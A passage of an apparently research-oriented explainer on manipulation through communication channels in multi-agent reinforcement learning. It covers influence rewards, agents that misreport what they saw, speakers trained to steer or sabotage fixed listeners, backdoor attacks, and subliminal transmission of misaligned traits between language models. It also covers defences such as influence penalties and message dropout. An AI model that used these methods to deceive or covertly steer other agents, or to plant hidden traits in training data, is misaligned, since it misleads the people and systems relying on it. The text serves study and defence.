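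*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) points out that the influence reward rewards an agent for its effect on others whether or not anyone benefits. For example, suppose the employer has stopped learning and hires with probability 0.9 after one symbol and 0.1 after the other. A professor that chooses each symbol by flipping a coin gives the employer no information about the candidates but still gets 0.53 bits of influence per letter, the most it can get from this employer.

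Eccles and colleagues ran into this problem when they gave their speakers an influence reward. In the task of adding two handwritten digits, the agents did not learn to communicate in any of 50 runs, and in Treasure Hunt the reward brought no significant improvement. They explain that, for a fixed listener, the most influential way of sending messages does not depend on what the speaker sees. The reward therefore doesn't push the speaker to send different messages in different situations.

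### Training listeners to be influenced

For their own listener bonus, they train a copy of the listener's policy that receives zeros in place of messages and learns to predict what the listener does on average. The listener then earns a bonus for the distance between its policy and the copy's, measured as the absolute difference in each action's probability, summed over actions. For the employer above, the distance is |0.9 − 0.5| + |0.1 − 0.5| = 0.8 after either symbol.

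In Treasure Hunt, no run without communication earned more than 13, so Eccles and colleagues counted any run that earned more as good. With a channel but no bonus, 28% of runs were good. This rose to 64% with only the listener's bonus, 84% with only the speaker's bonus for sending different messages in different situations, and 94% with both.

In the digit task, they also tracked how much each agent could gain from the channel at each stage of training. For the listener, this was the reward of the best possible response to the current speaker, minus the best reward possible without messages. With the listener's bonus, the speaker's potential gain rose first, because its messages now had effects. The listener's potential gain rose only later, once the speaker had learned to use those effects.

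For a while, messages influenced the listener even though they barely helped it. This did no lasting harm in these fully cooperative tasks, because the speaker and listener had the same goal. But a listener with such a bonus no longer learns only from its own game reward, so the argument that influence must help the listener doesn't apply to it.

### Information or manipulation?

Biologists had a similar debate decades earlier. In a 1978 chapter, "Animal Signals: Information or Manipulation?", Richard Dawkins and John Krebs described communication as a way for an animal to change another's behaviour to its own advantage, whether or not the receiver benefits. In 1984 they added that receivers also evolve, as "mind readers" that use signals to predict what the signaller will do.

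Noble, in *Cooperation, Conflict and the Evolution of Communication*, summarises their prediction that conflicting interests should lead to an arms race between manipulative signallers and sceptical receivers, with ever more costly signals, while common interests should lead to cheap "conspiratorial whispers". Other biologists have argued that receivers will heed a signal only if they benefit on average. Jaques and colleagues make the same argument, with training in place of natural selection.

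Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Communication under Competition*, apply the distinction to trained agents. They count an exchange as communication only if both sides gain from it, and as manipulation if one side dominates the other. They argue that neither measures of influence nor the sum of the agents' rewards can distinguish the two. A researcher who uses either to select agents may therefore select manipulators.

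One test uses a game on a circle. The speaker sees its own target, a random angle, and sends a message. The listener then chooses an angle without seeing its own target, which lies a fixed *b* degrees further round. Each agent's loss is the angle between the listener's choice and that agent's target. The agents want the same thing if *b* is 0, but if *b* is 180, their losses always add up to 180, so reducing one agent's loss raises the other's by the same amount. Without communication, the listener guesses and each agent's loss averages 90 degrees.

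The speaker chose from a fixed set of symbols and learned from its own reward. For each of seven values of *b*, Noukhovitch and colleagues tried 100 combinations of training settings and kept the one with the lowest total loss. Agents with partly conflicting interests learned to communicate, though the total loss grew with *b*. Communication broke down when *b* reached about 120 degrees, and at 180 degrees the messages carried no information. This fits Crawford and Sobel's theory of cheap talk.

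The researchers then let the speaker send a real number, drawn from a bell curve whose centre and spread it learned. Judged by total loss, these agents seemed to communicate better. But when *b* was 120 or 150, the listener came close to its own target every time, which left the speaker with a loss of nearly *b*, whereas sending noise would have given it a loss of only 90. The listener was exploiting the speaker, much like the mind readers Krebs and Dawkins described.

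The total loss can't be used to tell control from cooperative communication, because it is the same wherever the listener stops on the short arc between the two targets. If *b* is 120, the total is 120 whether each agent loses 60 or one loses 0 and the other loses 120. Measuring influence doesn't help either, since the message determines the listener's choice in both cases.

Noukhovitch and colleagues suggest selecting the agents with the lowest sum of squared losses, which favours an even split. In this example, the even split scores 7,200 and exploitation scores 14,400. Silence, with an average loss of 90 for each agent, scores 16,200, so exploitation still ranks above no communication. They call the measure only a heuristic and recommend also checking that both agents gain.

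The exploitation was partly a result of how the speaker was trained. In an appendix, Noukhovitch and colleagues report that it became much rarer when the speaker learned the logarithm of the spread instead of the spread itself. The two versions can produce the same messages, but one is easier to train. Exploitation also occurred in a few runs with discrete symbols.

### When silence pays

An agent may also gain by keeping a channel from working. In 2018, Cao and colleagues introduced a negotiation game in which two agents take turns proposing how to divide a pool of three kinds of items. Each agent values the items differently and privately, and both get nothing if they don't agree in time. Cao and colleagues concluded that self-interested agents fail to learn to use a cheap-talk channel in this game.

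Noukhovitch and colleagues trained the agents again and found that the agent that moved first took nearly everything when neither could see the other's proposals. Adding a channel for free symbols changed almost nothing. To find out why, they replaced the symbols with the option to reveal or hide each part of a proposal. The second agent tended to reveal its proposals, while the first hid everything. The agents divided the items much more evenly when they could see all proposals, so the first agent had good reason to hide its own.

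The researchers then changed the rules so that, to end the game with a deal, an agent had to propose the same division the other had just proposed instead of accepting it outright. Both agents now did badly without a communication channel. When they had one, both learned to use it and earned more, although the results fluctuated.

The first agent therefore stayed silent because silence increased its reward, not because it failed to learn. The result also shows that the gains from communication depend on what would happen without the channel. The same exchange of proposals lowers the first agent's reward under one ending rule and raises it under the other.

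### What "free to ignore" takes for granted

The freedom to ignore messages protects a listener only if it is still learning. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) trained six cooperating agents to explore a grid and share messages, with a reward for entering any cell that no agent had visited. They then replaced one of the six with an agent trained to maximize only its own reward, while the others' policies stayed fixed. Finally, the others resumed learning. The table gives the average reward per agent.

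| Situation | Each cooperating agent | Self-interested agent |
|---|---|---|
| All six cooperate and share messages | 67.1 | – |
| The self-interested agent can't send messages | 58.6 | 45.5 |
| It sends messages and the others' policies are fixed | 45.6 | 103.7 |
| It sends messages and the others learn again | 60.8 | 32.9 |

With the others' policies fixed, the self-interested agent more than doubled its reward by sending messages, while the others' reward fell. This is manipulation by any of the definitions above. Blumenkamp and Prorok trained another network to reconstruct what a sender had seen from its message. The cooperating agents' messages matched what they had seen, but the self-interested agent misreported which cells it had covered. It had been rewarded only for covering cells itself, not for deceiving the others.

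Once the other agents resumed learning, they recovered most of their loss, and the self-interested agent did worse than if it had never sent a message. The same pattern appeared in two other tasks. When the agents didn't compete for the same cells, the messages didn't affect performance. The argument of Jaques and colleagues holds up fairly well here for listeners that keep learning, but it doesn't apply to listeners whose training has stopped.

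A listener that is free to ignore messages may still not learn to ignore them. In the circle game, the speaker could have cut its loss from nearly 150 to 90 by sending noise, but it didn't learn to, apparently because of how its network represented the spread of its messages. A listener can fail in the same way if rewards arrive late or depend on many things besides the message.

The argument also assumes that the listener can tell which messages to ignore. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) describes an influence reward for language models that play Werewolf, a game in which a few players are secretly wolves and the rest, the villagers, try to vote them out. A wolf earns this reward when its messages lead other players to suspect one another or to avoid voting for wolves. A villager that ignored everyone would be safe from these messages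 but would miss what the other villagers know.

Several listeners may each be right to listen and still all end up worse off. For example, two agents in Harvest might live off one patch while a speaker points out every hidden apple. If one agent listens, the other does better by listening too, because otherwise it leaves those apples to the first. So both follow the messages, soon strip the patch bare, and end up worse off than they would have been without the speaker.

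### What an average can hide

Even if all these conditions hold, learning from reward protects the listener only on average. Suppose the professor recommends all 100 strong candidates and 50 of the 200 weak ones. The employer makes a profit of 50, so it has reason to keep following the letters, although a third of them cost it money. It can't ignore only those letters because they look the same as the rest.

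A single loss can also be much larger than a single gain. A listener that gains 1 from following a message on 99 occasions and loses 90 on the hundredth still comes out 9 ahead. A speaker that gains a great deal on that one occasion can therefore keep its influence by being helpful the rest of the time. Jaques and colleagues note that, when agents meet repeatedly, a speaker that lies will lose influence over time. This limits how often the speaker can mislead the listener, but not how much it can gain each time.

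A group's total or average reward also can't show that each listener gained. When Jaques and colleagues trained agents to maximise the group's total reward in Cleanup, they found no solution with a total above 20 in which every agent earned more than zero. Their influence agents, which had no such goal, still came out ahead when the researchers weighted the total by how equally the agents shared it.

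The argument also proves less than Jaques and colleagues need. At best, it shows that the listener does no worse than if it ignored the messages. The professor's best scheme meets this condition, but the employer gains nothing from it.

The test of Noukhovitch and colleagues has the same weakness. When the professor recommends 49% of the weak candidates, both sides gain, but the professor gets nearly all of the benefit. In the circle game with *b* at 80, a listener that always hits its own target cuts its loss from 90 to 0 and the speaker's from 90 to 80. Both examples pass the test. Reporting how much each side gained is more informative than reporting only whether both did.

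A designer can also make the speaker's reward depend on the listener's. *PIMAEX* (2025) multiplies an agent's influence by the reward of the agent it influenced, so a speaker that leads another agent into a loss shares that loss.

### Reading the measures together

A speaker can control a listener and cooperate with it at the same time. A speaker that guides the landmark listener to the right place controls it completely, and both gain. In the circle game, the speaker's numbers were highly informative, but the speaker lost by sending them. An experimenter therefore needs to ask separately how far messages determine the listener's actions, what they reveal about the state, and what each side gains compared with having no channel.

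In the table for the letter game, the employer hires exactly the candidates the professor recommends. The employer sees only the letter, so the number of bits it carries about the decision is also its average influence. Both gains are per candidate, compared with a game without letters, in which the employer hires nobody.

| Whom the professor recommends | Bits about the decision | Bits about the candidate | Professor's gain | Employer's gain |
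|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only strong candidates | 0.92 | 0.92 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| All strong and half of the weak | 0.92 | 0.25 | 2/3 | 0 |
| All strong and three quarters of the weak | 0.65 | 0.11 | 5/6 | −1/6 |
| Half of all candidates, by coin flip | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | −1/6 |
| Everyone | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1/3 |

Influence is the same in the first two rows, although the employer gets half of the total gain in one and none in the other. Influence is highest for the coin flip, which gives the employer no information. An employer that kept learning would tolerate the first two schemes but eventually stop following the other three. Those three rows describe an employer that learned to trust an honest professor and then stopped learning.

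The difference between the two columns of bits shows that the letters determine more about the decision than they reveal about the candidate. This is a warning sign of manipulation, but not proof. In the example of gold and silver hidden at the landmarks, a symbol that means only "go to red" also leaves out part of the state, yet the listener loses nothing. The omission matters if the missing information would have changed what the listener wanted to do. The employer would have wanted to act differently, since half of the candidates it hires in the second row are weak.

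If the listener also makes its own observations, the experimenter should calculate how many bits the message carries about the listener's action separately for each observation. Lowe and colleagues note that researchers still need measures that distinguish a message that prompts an action from one that shares an observation. One candidate is the test that Chen's game suggested, which holds the message constant.

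Agents can earn high rewards without agreeing on what a message means. In *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025), some pairs earned the maximum reward even though the two agents interpreted the signals differently. These pairs could not adapt to new agents. An experimenter who wants to know what a symbol does should therefore also test each agent with other partners.

The gains take the most work to measure, because they require training the agents again without a channel, preferably many times. The experimenter should also check how the listener's gain varies across situations, since an average can hide a rare large loss. The last row of the table shows why the retraining is worthwhile. When the professor recommends everyone, the letters carry no information and their measured influence is zero. The experimenter can discover that the letters changed every decision only by comparing against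 an employer that never received them.

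## Can a speaker control a listener through a channel that tells it nothing?

The employer listens to the professor because only the professor knows how good the candidates are. A rational listener that could see everything the speaker sees would gain nothing from messages, and a speaker with other goals should have no influence over it. But Lu, Willi and colleagues (2023) found in *Adversarial Cheap Talk* that a speaker in this position could still slow or speed up a neural network's learning, or prepare the network to be steered later.

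### A message the listener could work out for itself

In their model, the listener learns an ordinary task and observes the full state *s*. The speaker adds a message *m* = *f*(*s*) to each observation, where *f* is a fixed rule, so the same state always comes with the same message. The speaker can't hide any part of the state, change how the world responds, alter the reward or add randomness. It doesn't see the listener's actions or the weights of its network. (Lu and colleagues call the speaker the adversary and the listener the victim.)

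Suppose the landmark listener can see the goal's colour. It then learns nothing new about the goal from the message, even if symbol 2 always goes with red and someone who saw only the symbols could learn the goal from them. Given the state *s* and the listener's action, the message *m* doesn't change the probability of any reward or next state, so the best action given *s* and *m* is the best action given *s* alone. The robots that had a compass were in a similar position, and their signalling died out.

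### Two kinds of listener that the speaker can't hold back

Lu and colleagues prove two propositions about which listeners are safe. The first concerns a listener that keeps a table with an entry for each combination of state and message. With three goals and three symbols, the table has nine entries. Because the speaker's rule is fixed, each goal always comes with the same symbol, so the listener uses only three of the nine. A different rule would make it use a different three. If all the entries for a goal start with the same values, the listener learns the same behaviour at the same speed under any rule, and the speaker has no influence.

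The second proposition covers any learning method guaranteed to find an optimal policy. Adding *f*(*s*) to the state only relabels each state, so the task with messages is an ordinary task of the same kind, and the highest reward the listener can earn is unchanged. A method that always finds an optimal policy in such tasks will therefore find one here too.

The first result holds only if the speaker keeps to its rule. If the speaker switched to new symbols after training, the listener would look up entries it had never filled in. The speaker could therefore disrupt what the listener had learned, but could not choose what the listener did instead. The second result shows where learning ends, but not how long it takes.

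Neither proposition covers neural networks, which don't store a separate entry for each input and generally have no guarantee of reaching the best policy when trained with reinforcement learning. Any control over them must come from how they learn, particularly how they generalise between inputs. In an interview on the podcast TalkRL, Jakob Foerster, who co-wrote the paper, gives this explanation for the effect.

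### How a lesson spreads from one state to another

A very small learner can show the mechanism. Suppose it must keep a pole upright on a cart by pushing the cart towards the side the pole leans to. Its input *x* is 1 when the pole leans right and −1 when it leans left. It computes a score *wx* + *vm*, where *m* is the speaker's message, and pushes right if the score is positive and left if it is negative. Both weights, *w* and *v*, start at zero.

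Now the pole leans right, the learner happens to push right, and this works. Learning raises each weight in proportion to its input, so *w* grows by *x* and *v* by *m*, both multiplied by a small step size. The score in another situation, with inputs *x*′ and *m*′, then changes by the step size times

*xx*′ + *mm*′.

The table shows this change under three rules for the speaker. The learner needs a positive score when the pole leans right and a negative score when it leans left.

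| The speaker's rule | Change in score when the pole leans right | Change in score when the pole leans left |
|---|---|---|
| Always send 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Send 3 for right and −3 for left | +10 | −10 |
| Always send 3 | +10 | +8 |

Under the second rule, the learner learns ten times as much from one success as it would without messages. Under the third, the same success makes the learner push the wrong way when the pole leans left, even though a constant message carries no information. Later failures can correct this, but the pole keeps falling until they do. A learner that used a table would change only the entry it had just used, so under any of these rules, what it learned in one state could not affect what it did in another.

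The second rule also lets the speaker control the learner later. Every update changes *v* by three times as much as *w*, so a trained learner has weights *w* = *k* and *v* = 3*k* for some positive *k*. When the pole leans right and the message is 3, the score is *k* + 9*k* = 10*k*, and the learner pushes right. If the speaker sends −3 instead, the score is *k* − 9*k* = −8*k*, and the learner pushes left even though the pole leans right. Any message below −1/3 would have the same effect.

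Training did not discourage this dependence, because the message *m* was always three times *x*. The learner would have made the same pushes and received the same reward by relying on *x*, on *m* or on any mixture of the two.

### Speakers that slow or speed up learning

Lu and colleagues first looked for speakers that change how well a network learns. They scored each speaker's rule by the listener's average reward over its entire training, which reflects both how fast the listener learns and how good it becomes. The goal was to raise this average for a helpful speaker or lower it for a harmful one. The researchers trained new listeners from start to finish with slightly different speakers and repeatedly shifted the rule towards the variants that worked better.

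The speakers in persuasion experiments looked less far ahead. For example, Lin and colleagues' signalling gradient leaves out how current messages change what the listener learns later. A score based on complete training runs includes all of these later effects, although the speaker never calculates them.

The tasks were Cartpole (balancing a pole on a cart), Pendulum (swinging a rod up and holding it there), Reacher (moving a jointed arm to a target) and the video game Breakout. Harmful speakers slowed the listeners' learning and helpful ones sped it up. Recordings on the project page of *Adversarial Cheap Talk* show what listeners learned in the first three tasks.

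| Task | With a helpful speaker | With a harmful speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | Balances the pole for the full 200 steps | Balances the pole but often runs into the edge first |
| Pendulum | Holds the rod upright | Keeps the rod spinning |
| Reacher | Moves the arm to the target | Spins the arm instead of heading for the target |

The project page also reports that the listeners' actions were highly correlated with the messages. This is weak evidence of influence, because actions and messages both depend on the state and would be correlated even if the listeners ignored the channel. The differences in training results are much stronger evidence.

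A message can help a listener that already sees the full state, because the listener may still not know what to do. A speaker that has worked out the right action, or done the deliberating in Lewis's terms, can send a number that corresponds to it. The listener then has a simpler rule to learn. Lu and colleagues describe such messages as useful features.

The researchers also tried an adversary from an earlier method, robust adversarial reinforcement learning, in which the adversary learns alongside the agent and tries to lower the agent's reward. The listener learned to ignore the channel, as one would expect from the argument that listeners are free to ignore harmful messages. This suggests that the harm in the main experiment came from optimising the speaker over whole training runs, not simply from giving an adversary a channel.

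### Useless inputs without an adversary

Networks can also fail to ignore irrelevant inputs that nobody designed to mislead them. Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026), in *Discovering What You Can Control*, added numbers to the observations in simulated control tasks. These numbers had no effect on the tasks or their rewards. They drifted or oscillated by themselves, and some resembled real measurements or tended to change as an episode went on.

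In a hard version of Reacher with six useful inputs, agents scored 925 on average when they received only those six, and 12 when they also received 50 useless ones. Agents were more robust in a walking task with 24 useful inputs, scoring 902 with 50 useless inputs but only 414 with 100. Liu and colleagues attribute these drops to limited network capacity and training, and expect that a large enough network could learn to ignore the useless inputs. The drops make it less surprising that a carefully chosen message can do harm, though Lu and colleagues' messages were functions of the state, not independent noise.

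Bad early learning can also become permanent, because an agent's policy determines what data it learns from. *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) analyses an agent that must represent three features with only two dimensions. Under its current action, features 1 and 2 never matter at the same time, so the best representation merges them. The alternative action sometimes requires the agent to tell them apart.

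With the merged representation, the current action earns 0 and the alternative −0.5. The alternative would earn 0.5 if the agent switched to it and then adapted its representation. But an agent that has learned to avoid the alternative has little reason to adapt, because its representation is already the best possible one for the data it collects. Shi and colleagues prove that the agent can keep the worse policy indefinitely, and that its initial preference between the two actions determines which policy it ends up with.

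They did not study messages, but their result shows how interference early in training could have lasting effects. The project page of *Adversarial Cheap Talk* similarly describes the behaviour learned with harmful speakers as strategies that seem to be the best of those nearby but not the best overall.

### Steering a trained listener

In the second set of experiments, the speaker used one rule while the listener trained and another afterwards. The listener trained only on its own task and stopped learning when the rule changed. Lu and colleagues optimised the two rules together to make the second as effective as possible at steering the trained listener towards a goal the speaker chose.

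Under the first rule, the listeners generally did their own tasks well. As soon as the second rule replaced it, they began to serve the speaker's goal. In Cartpole, the cart moved to a position the speaker had chosen and stayed there. The pendulum held an angle other than upright, and the arm in Reacher went to a yellow circle instead of the blue one it had trained to reach.

The listeners pursued these goals nearly as well as an agent that controlled the cart, rod or arm directly. The speaker could not see a listener's weights and had only one attempt with each finished listener, so it could not learn by trial and error how a particular network responded. It had to rely on habits that the first rule produced in every new listener.

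The speaker's control depended on the training messages. When Lu and colleagues used random messages during training and optimised only the later ones, the speaker steered the listener less well. This suggests that the later messages did more than confuse the network with unfamiliar inputs, because that effect should depend much less on the choice of training messages. Confusion also would not explain why the arm went to the yellow circle.

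Researchers' tests for influence could easily miss this kind of control. In training, each state comes with only one message, so the listener's policy after that message is also its average policy, and the influence measure of Jaques and colleagues is zero. Training another listener without the channel might not reveal the control either, because the first listener's reward looks good until the speaker changes its rule.

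Replacing the messages with zeros could also be misleading. When the pole leans right and the message is 0, the small learner with the pole has a score of *k*, so it still pushes in the correct direction. An experimenter who tried only zeros would correctly conclude that the learner doesn't need the channel, but might wrongly infer that the channel can't control it. Trying many different messages in the same state would show that the learner's action depends on the message.

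### Influence on actions and influence on learning

In the interview, Foerster distinguishes between changing what another agent does now and changing what it learns. Standard reinforcement learning already accounts for the first, because an agent observes how others react during an episode and how their reactions affect its reward. It usually leaves out the second, which works through the data that others later train on.

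Foerster gives the example of cycling in San Francisco, where he could ride more aggressively around Waymo's self-driving cars because he knew they were very passive. A car that gives way avoids an immediate conflict but teaches cyclists to push in later. Foerster says the cars would honk if they took this into account.

Researchers call the deliberate use of such effects opponent shaping. In one of Foerster's methods, an agent treats each episode as a single move in a longer game, in which the other agent's policy is part of the state. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agent can defect and still push a simple learner into cooperating. Two agents that both use the method end up cooperating. These agents can reward and punish each other through their moves, but the speaker in *Adversarial Cheap Talk* can do neither.

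*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) tests whether one language model can shape another just by having more information about the game. In one configuration, a player with richer observations earned 2.60 while its opponent earned 1.38. But a player trained to shape that same opponent consistently earned the maximum. The paper concludes that extra observations are not enough, and that shaping requires an agent to observe the other's learning indirectly and respond to it from one episode to the next.

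Lu and colleagues' speaker is a partial exception. Its rule is fixed while the listener trains, so the speaker can't respond to anything the listener learns. But the rule comes from a search over earlier training runs, so it exploits how such listeners usually learn.

Other researchers have used more powerful means to influence learning. In *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024) alter the agent's training data. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) considers an attacker who changes how the simulated environment behaves.

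A related effect can occur without anyone searching for it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues took a language model that preferred owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a second model on them. The second model also came to prefer owls, although the numbers had nothing to do with animals. This happened only when both models started from the same base model. The published version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, reports that broadly misaligned behaviour can pass between models in the same way.

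As in *Adversarial Cheap Talk*, subliminal learning depends on how the learner generalises rather than on what the data mean. It also seems to depend on how the learner is trained. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found the effect in open-weight models when they used LoRA, a common method that trains a small addition to the original weights and leaves those weights unchanged, but the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights.

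The effect also depended on context. In one of their tests, a model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals before training on the numbers. After training, it did so in 50.4% of answers when given the same standing instructions as in training, but in only 12.9% when given no instructions. Nief and colleagues could not check whether their explanation also covers the OpenAI models in the original study, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

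### What it takes to ignore a message

In economic theory, a rational listener can always ignore messages. A neural network has to learn to ignore a channel, and training pushes it to do so only if attending to the channel lowers its reward. If the messages accurately track the state, the network can come to depend on them and still earn full reward. Training may be over by the time this dependence becomes harmful, as it was for the fixed policies that Blumenkamp and Prorok's self-interested agent exploited.

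Harmful speakers pose a different problem, because the listener loses reward during training and still doesn't escape the speaker's control. The loss gives it a reason to change, but even if a better policy that ignores the message exists, the listener's learning method may not find it.

It is harder to say how far the danger extends beyond these experiments. The tasks were small, and the speaker's messages accompanied every observation throughout training. The search also took a lot of computation, because scoring each candidate rule meant training new listeners from start to finish. That is feasible for a small network that trains quickly, but it would take an enormous amount of computation for a large language model.

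The search also required knowing what type of learner the listener would be, since it used listeners of that type. It did not require the weights of any particular listener, so it only has to be run once, and the resulting rules can then work on new listeners of the same type. Foerster suggests that someone might exploit data that people include in training without checking, such as stock market orders placed so far from the current price that they are unlikely to be filled. The experiments did not test this in a real market.

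## Which constraints on the listener limit what a message can do?

The designer of a listener chooses its network, how it trains and whether it keeps learning. Each of these choices can limit a speaker's power over the listener, which is useful because the designer often can't choose who will send it messages.

### A price on being influenced

*Coordinating Policies Among Multiple Agents via an Intelligent Communication Channel* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2022) penalizes a listener for responding to messages. Each agent writes only to a shared facilitator, a network with a small memory that combines the agents' reports and sends each agent a message in return. The agent uses this message only to pick one of three policies that all the agents share. That policy then chooses moves based on the agent's own observation.

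A facilitator that hears from everyone could end up commanding everyone. To keep it from becoming a central controller, Liu and colleagues subtract a penalty from each agent's reward:

β Σᵢ π(*i* | *o*, *m*) ln [π(*i* | *o*, *m*) / π(*i* | *o*)].

Here *i* is the policy the agent picks, π(*i* | *o*) is how often it would pick that policy without the message, and β sets the size of the penalty. Jaques and colleagues added the sum to the speaker's reward as a measure of influence, but here it is subtracted from the listener's reward. With natural logarithms, the sum is in nats, each about 1.44 bits. Because the message affects moves only through the choice of policy, it can't carry more information about the moves than about that choice.

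Liu and colleagues compare the arrangement to a herd of deer. Each deer grazes by default. When one senses danger, the facilitator passes on the alarm and suggests escaping north or east, but each deer avoids the trees on its own.

In the main test, drones had to keep moving ghosts out of view. The facilitator improved results by about 45% over both silence and direct messages between pairs of agents, and the pool of policies added a further 25%. The penalty made learning converge faster, and it worked better when applied to the choice of policy than to individual moves. So limiting influence need not hurt a team that shares one goal. The experiments don't show whether the penalty would restrain a facilitator with a different goal, because every facilitator shared the team's goal.

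In a later version, *Stateful Active Facilitator* (2022), the facilitator's messages reach only the critic that guides training, and trained agents act on their own observations. The facilitator can therefore affect what an agent learns, but it can't steer the agent after training.

### What a small divergence allows

By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, a message that changes the listener's policy by a divergence of *D* nats can change the probability of any action by at most √(*D*/2). For *D* = 0.02 this limit is 0.1, so a listener that goes right half the time can go right at most about 60% of the time after a message. The probability of a rare action can change less. An action that the listener takes once in 1,000 steps can become about 12 times as likely, but its probability is then still only 1.2%.

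These small changes add up when the speaker pushes in the same direction at every step. The table compares 100 steps without messages to 100 steps in which each message uses its full allowance of 0.02 nats.

| Over 100 steps | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of steps to the right | 50 | 60 |
| Chance of at least 55 steps to the right | 18% | 87% |
| Chance of taking the rare action at least once | 10% | 71% |

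The divergences of successive steps add, so after *T* steps the total is at most 0.02*T*, and the probability of any outcome of the episode can change by at most 0.1√*T*. This limit is 0.5 after 25 steps and reaches 1 after 100, where it no longer constrains the outcome. To keep every outcome of a 100-step episode within 0.1 of its normal probability, the designer can allow only 0.0002 nats of divergence per step. No action's probability could then change by more than 0.01 at any step.

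A penalty is also weaker than a cap. It applies to the average divergence, so a listener can ignore most messages and obey a few completely. If the listener would otherwise choose between two actions with equal probability, complete obedience produces a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. An average of 0.02 nats therefore allows complete obedience on about three steps in 100, and those may be the steps that matter most to the speaker.

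As with the influence measure, a speaker that always gives the same order goes undetected if the baseline π(*i* | *o*) is an average over messages. Taking the baseline from an agent trained without the channel avoids this problem.

### Charging for risk

The divergence penalty discourages good advice as much as bad advice. In *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, Li and Dennis (2024) penalise something closer to harm, a co-player's power over an agent, which they define by how far the co-player could affect the agent's reward. They train agents to balance task reward against this power, and prove that an equilibrium always exists in which every agent strikes this balance as well as it can.

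*The Power in Communication* (Piazza, Behzadan and Sarkadi, 2024) extended the idea to messages. Its penalty depends on the gap between the reward the listener expects after the actual message and the reward it would expect after the worst message the speaker could send.

In one test, three predators searched a small grid for prey. Predators trained without the penalty always succeeded when they cooperated and shared messages, succeeded 84% of the time with the channel switched off, and never succeeded in a competitive setting with the channel on. Those trained with it succeeded every time in all three conditions.

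In the second test, an agent had to open its door together with a partner, and a third agent reported whether the partner was friendly. The reward was 1 for finishing in two steps and 1/2 for finishing in three. An agent that trusted the reports finished in two. The penalty made the agent take three steps even though the reports in training were accurate, which lowered its reward there to 0.46. Against hostile reports it earned 0.50, compared with 0.37 for an agent trained without the penalty.

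Piazza and colleagues point out that the penalty needs tuning for each environment and works only if the task has another acceptable solution, such as the door agent's option to wait and look. The landmark listener has no such option and can only walk to the middle.

### When reluctance improves the messages

So far, the speaker has sent the same messages regardless of the listener's constraint, but it may send better ones if it knows about the constraint. Suppose the employer hires 10% of candidates by default and incurs a penalty of 0.25 for each nat by which a letter moves it from that default. If it expects to gain *g* by hiring a candidate, its best response is to multiply its default odds of hiring by e^(*g*/0.25).

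| Weak candidates the professor recommends | Expected gain from hiring after a recommendation | Chance that the employer hires | Professor's reward per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 86% | 0.29 |
| A quarter | 1/3 | 30% | 0.15 |
| Half | 0 | 10% | 0.07 |

The professor now does best by being honest. The employer earns about 0.28 per candidate before the penalty, whereas an unconstrained employer earns nothing under the professor's best scheme. This assumes that the professor knows how reluctant the employer is and that the employer can work out what each letter means.

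Su, Kempe and Subramanian (2021), in *On the benefits of being constrained when receiving signals*, prove a related result for a listener that is limited in how often it may take the speaker's preferred action. In their example, a hiring committee asks a professor about two students. He praises both, but admits which is stronger once the committee explains that it can interview only one.

In the letter game, suppose the professor benefits from every hire, and slightly more from a strong one. If the employer may hire at most half of the candidates, the professor recommends all the strong ones and a quarter of the weak ones, and the employer earns 1/6 per candidate. If the limit is one third, the professor recommends only strong candidates and the employer earns the full 1/3.

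Su and colleagues show that, with two states and two actions, a tighter limit never hurts the listener under two mild conditions. First, whichever action the listener takes, the speaker must prefer that it fit the state. Second, the limit must still allow the listener to match the state every time. The result fails with three states, and they give an example in which a tighter limit makes the listener strictly worse off.

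### A smaller vocabulary

A designer can also restrict how much the channel carries. A message of *k* bits has 2^*k* possible values, so for any one observation the listener has at most 2^*k* different responses. With one bit, a speaker can send the landmark listener to at most two places.

Limiting each message to one bit limits the number of commands but not the harm each can do, since one of the two places the speaker can name may be the worst on the map. The professor needs only one bit, "hire" or "don't hire", to capture the whole gain from the letters. Over 100 steps, one bit per step still allows 2^100 sequences of messages. A single bit is 0.69 nats, about 35 times the divergence in the example above.

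Aybas and Turkel (2019), in *Persuasion with Coarse Communication*, calculate how much reward a speaker that can commit to a scheme loses by having only a few messages. A loan officer, for example, may have to sum up a borrower in one of a bank's fixed grades. Any single grade can still be perfectly precise. If the speaker's worst possible reward is set to zero, going from *k* messages to *k* + 1 raises its best reward by at most a fraction 2/(*k* − 1). A third message can therefore at most triple the speaker's best reward, and a twelfth can raise it by at most a fifth.

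The listener may also lose. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be at any of four landmarks. The listener gains 2/3 by going to the right one, loses 1 by going to a wrong one and gets 0 by staying put, so it goes to a landmark only if the prize is at least 60% likely to be there. The speaker gets 1 whenever the listener goes anywhere. Aybas and Turkel's solution for this kind of game gives the following results.

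| Messages available | How often the listener goes | Listener's highest possible average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never | 0 |
| 2 | 42% of the time | 0 |
| 3 | Always | 0.25 |
| 4 | Always | 0.67 |

With two messages, one must tell the listener to stay put. The speaker uses the other for a single landmark, but also sends it in as many false cases as the listener will tolerate, so the listener gains nothing. A third message lets the speaker name three landmarks and get the listener to go every time. Here, cutting the vocabulary from three messages to two reduces the speaker's reward by more than half and removes any chance of the listener gaining from the channel.

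### Training for silence

Another approach is to make the listener less dependent on messages. In *Message-Dropout*, Kim, Cho and Sung (2019) randomly remove whole messages from the listener's input during training and rescale the network's weights to compensate. Because any message may be missing, the network has to learn to act without it. They found that a suitable dropout rate sped up learning and made agents robust to communication errors afterwards.

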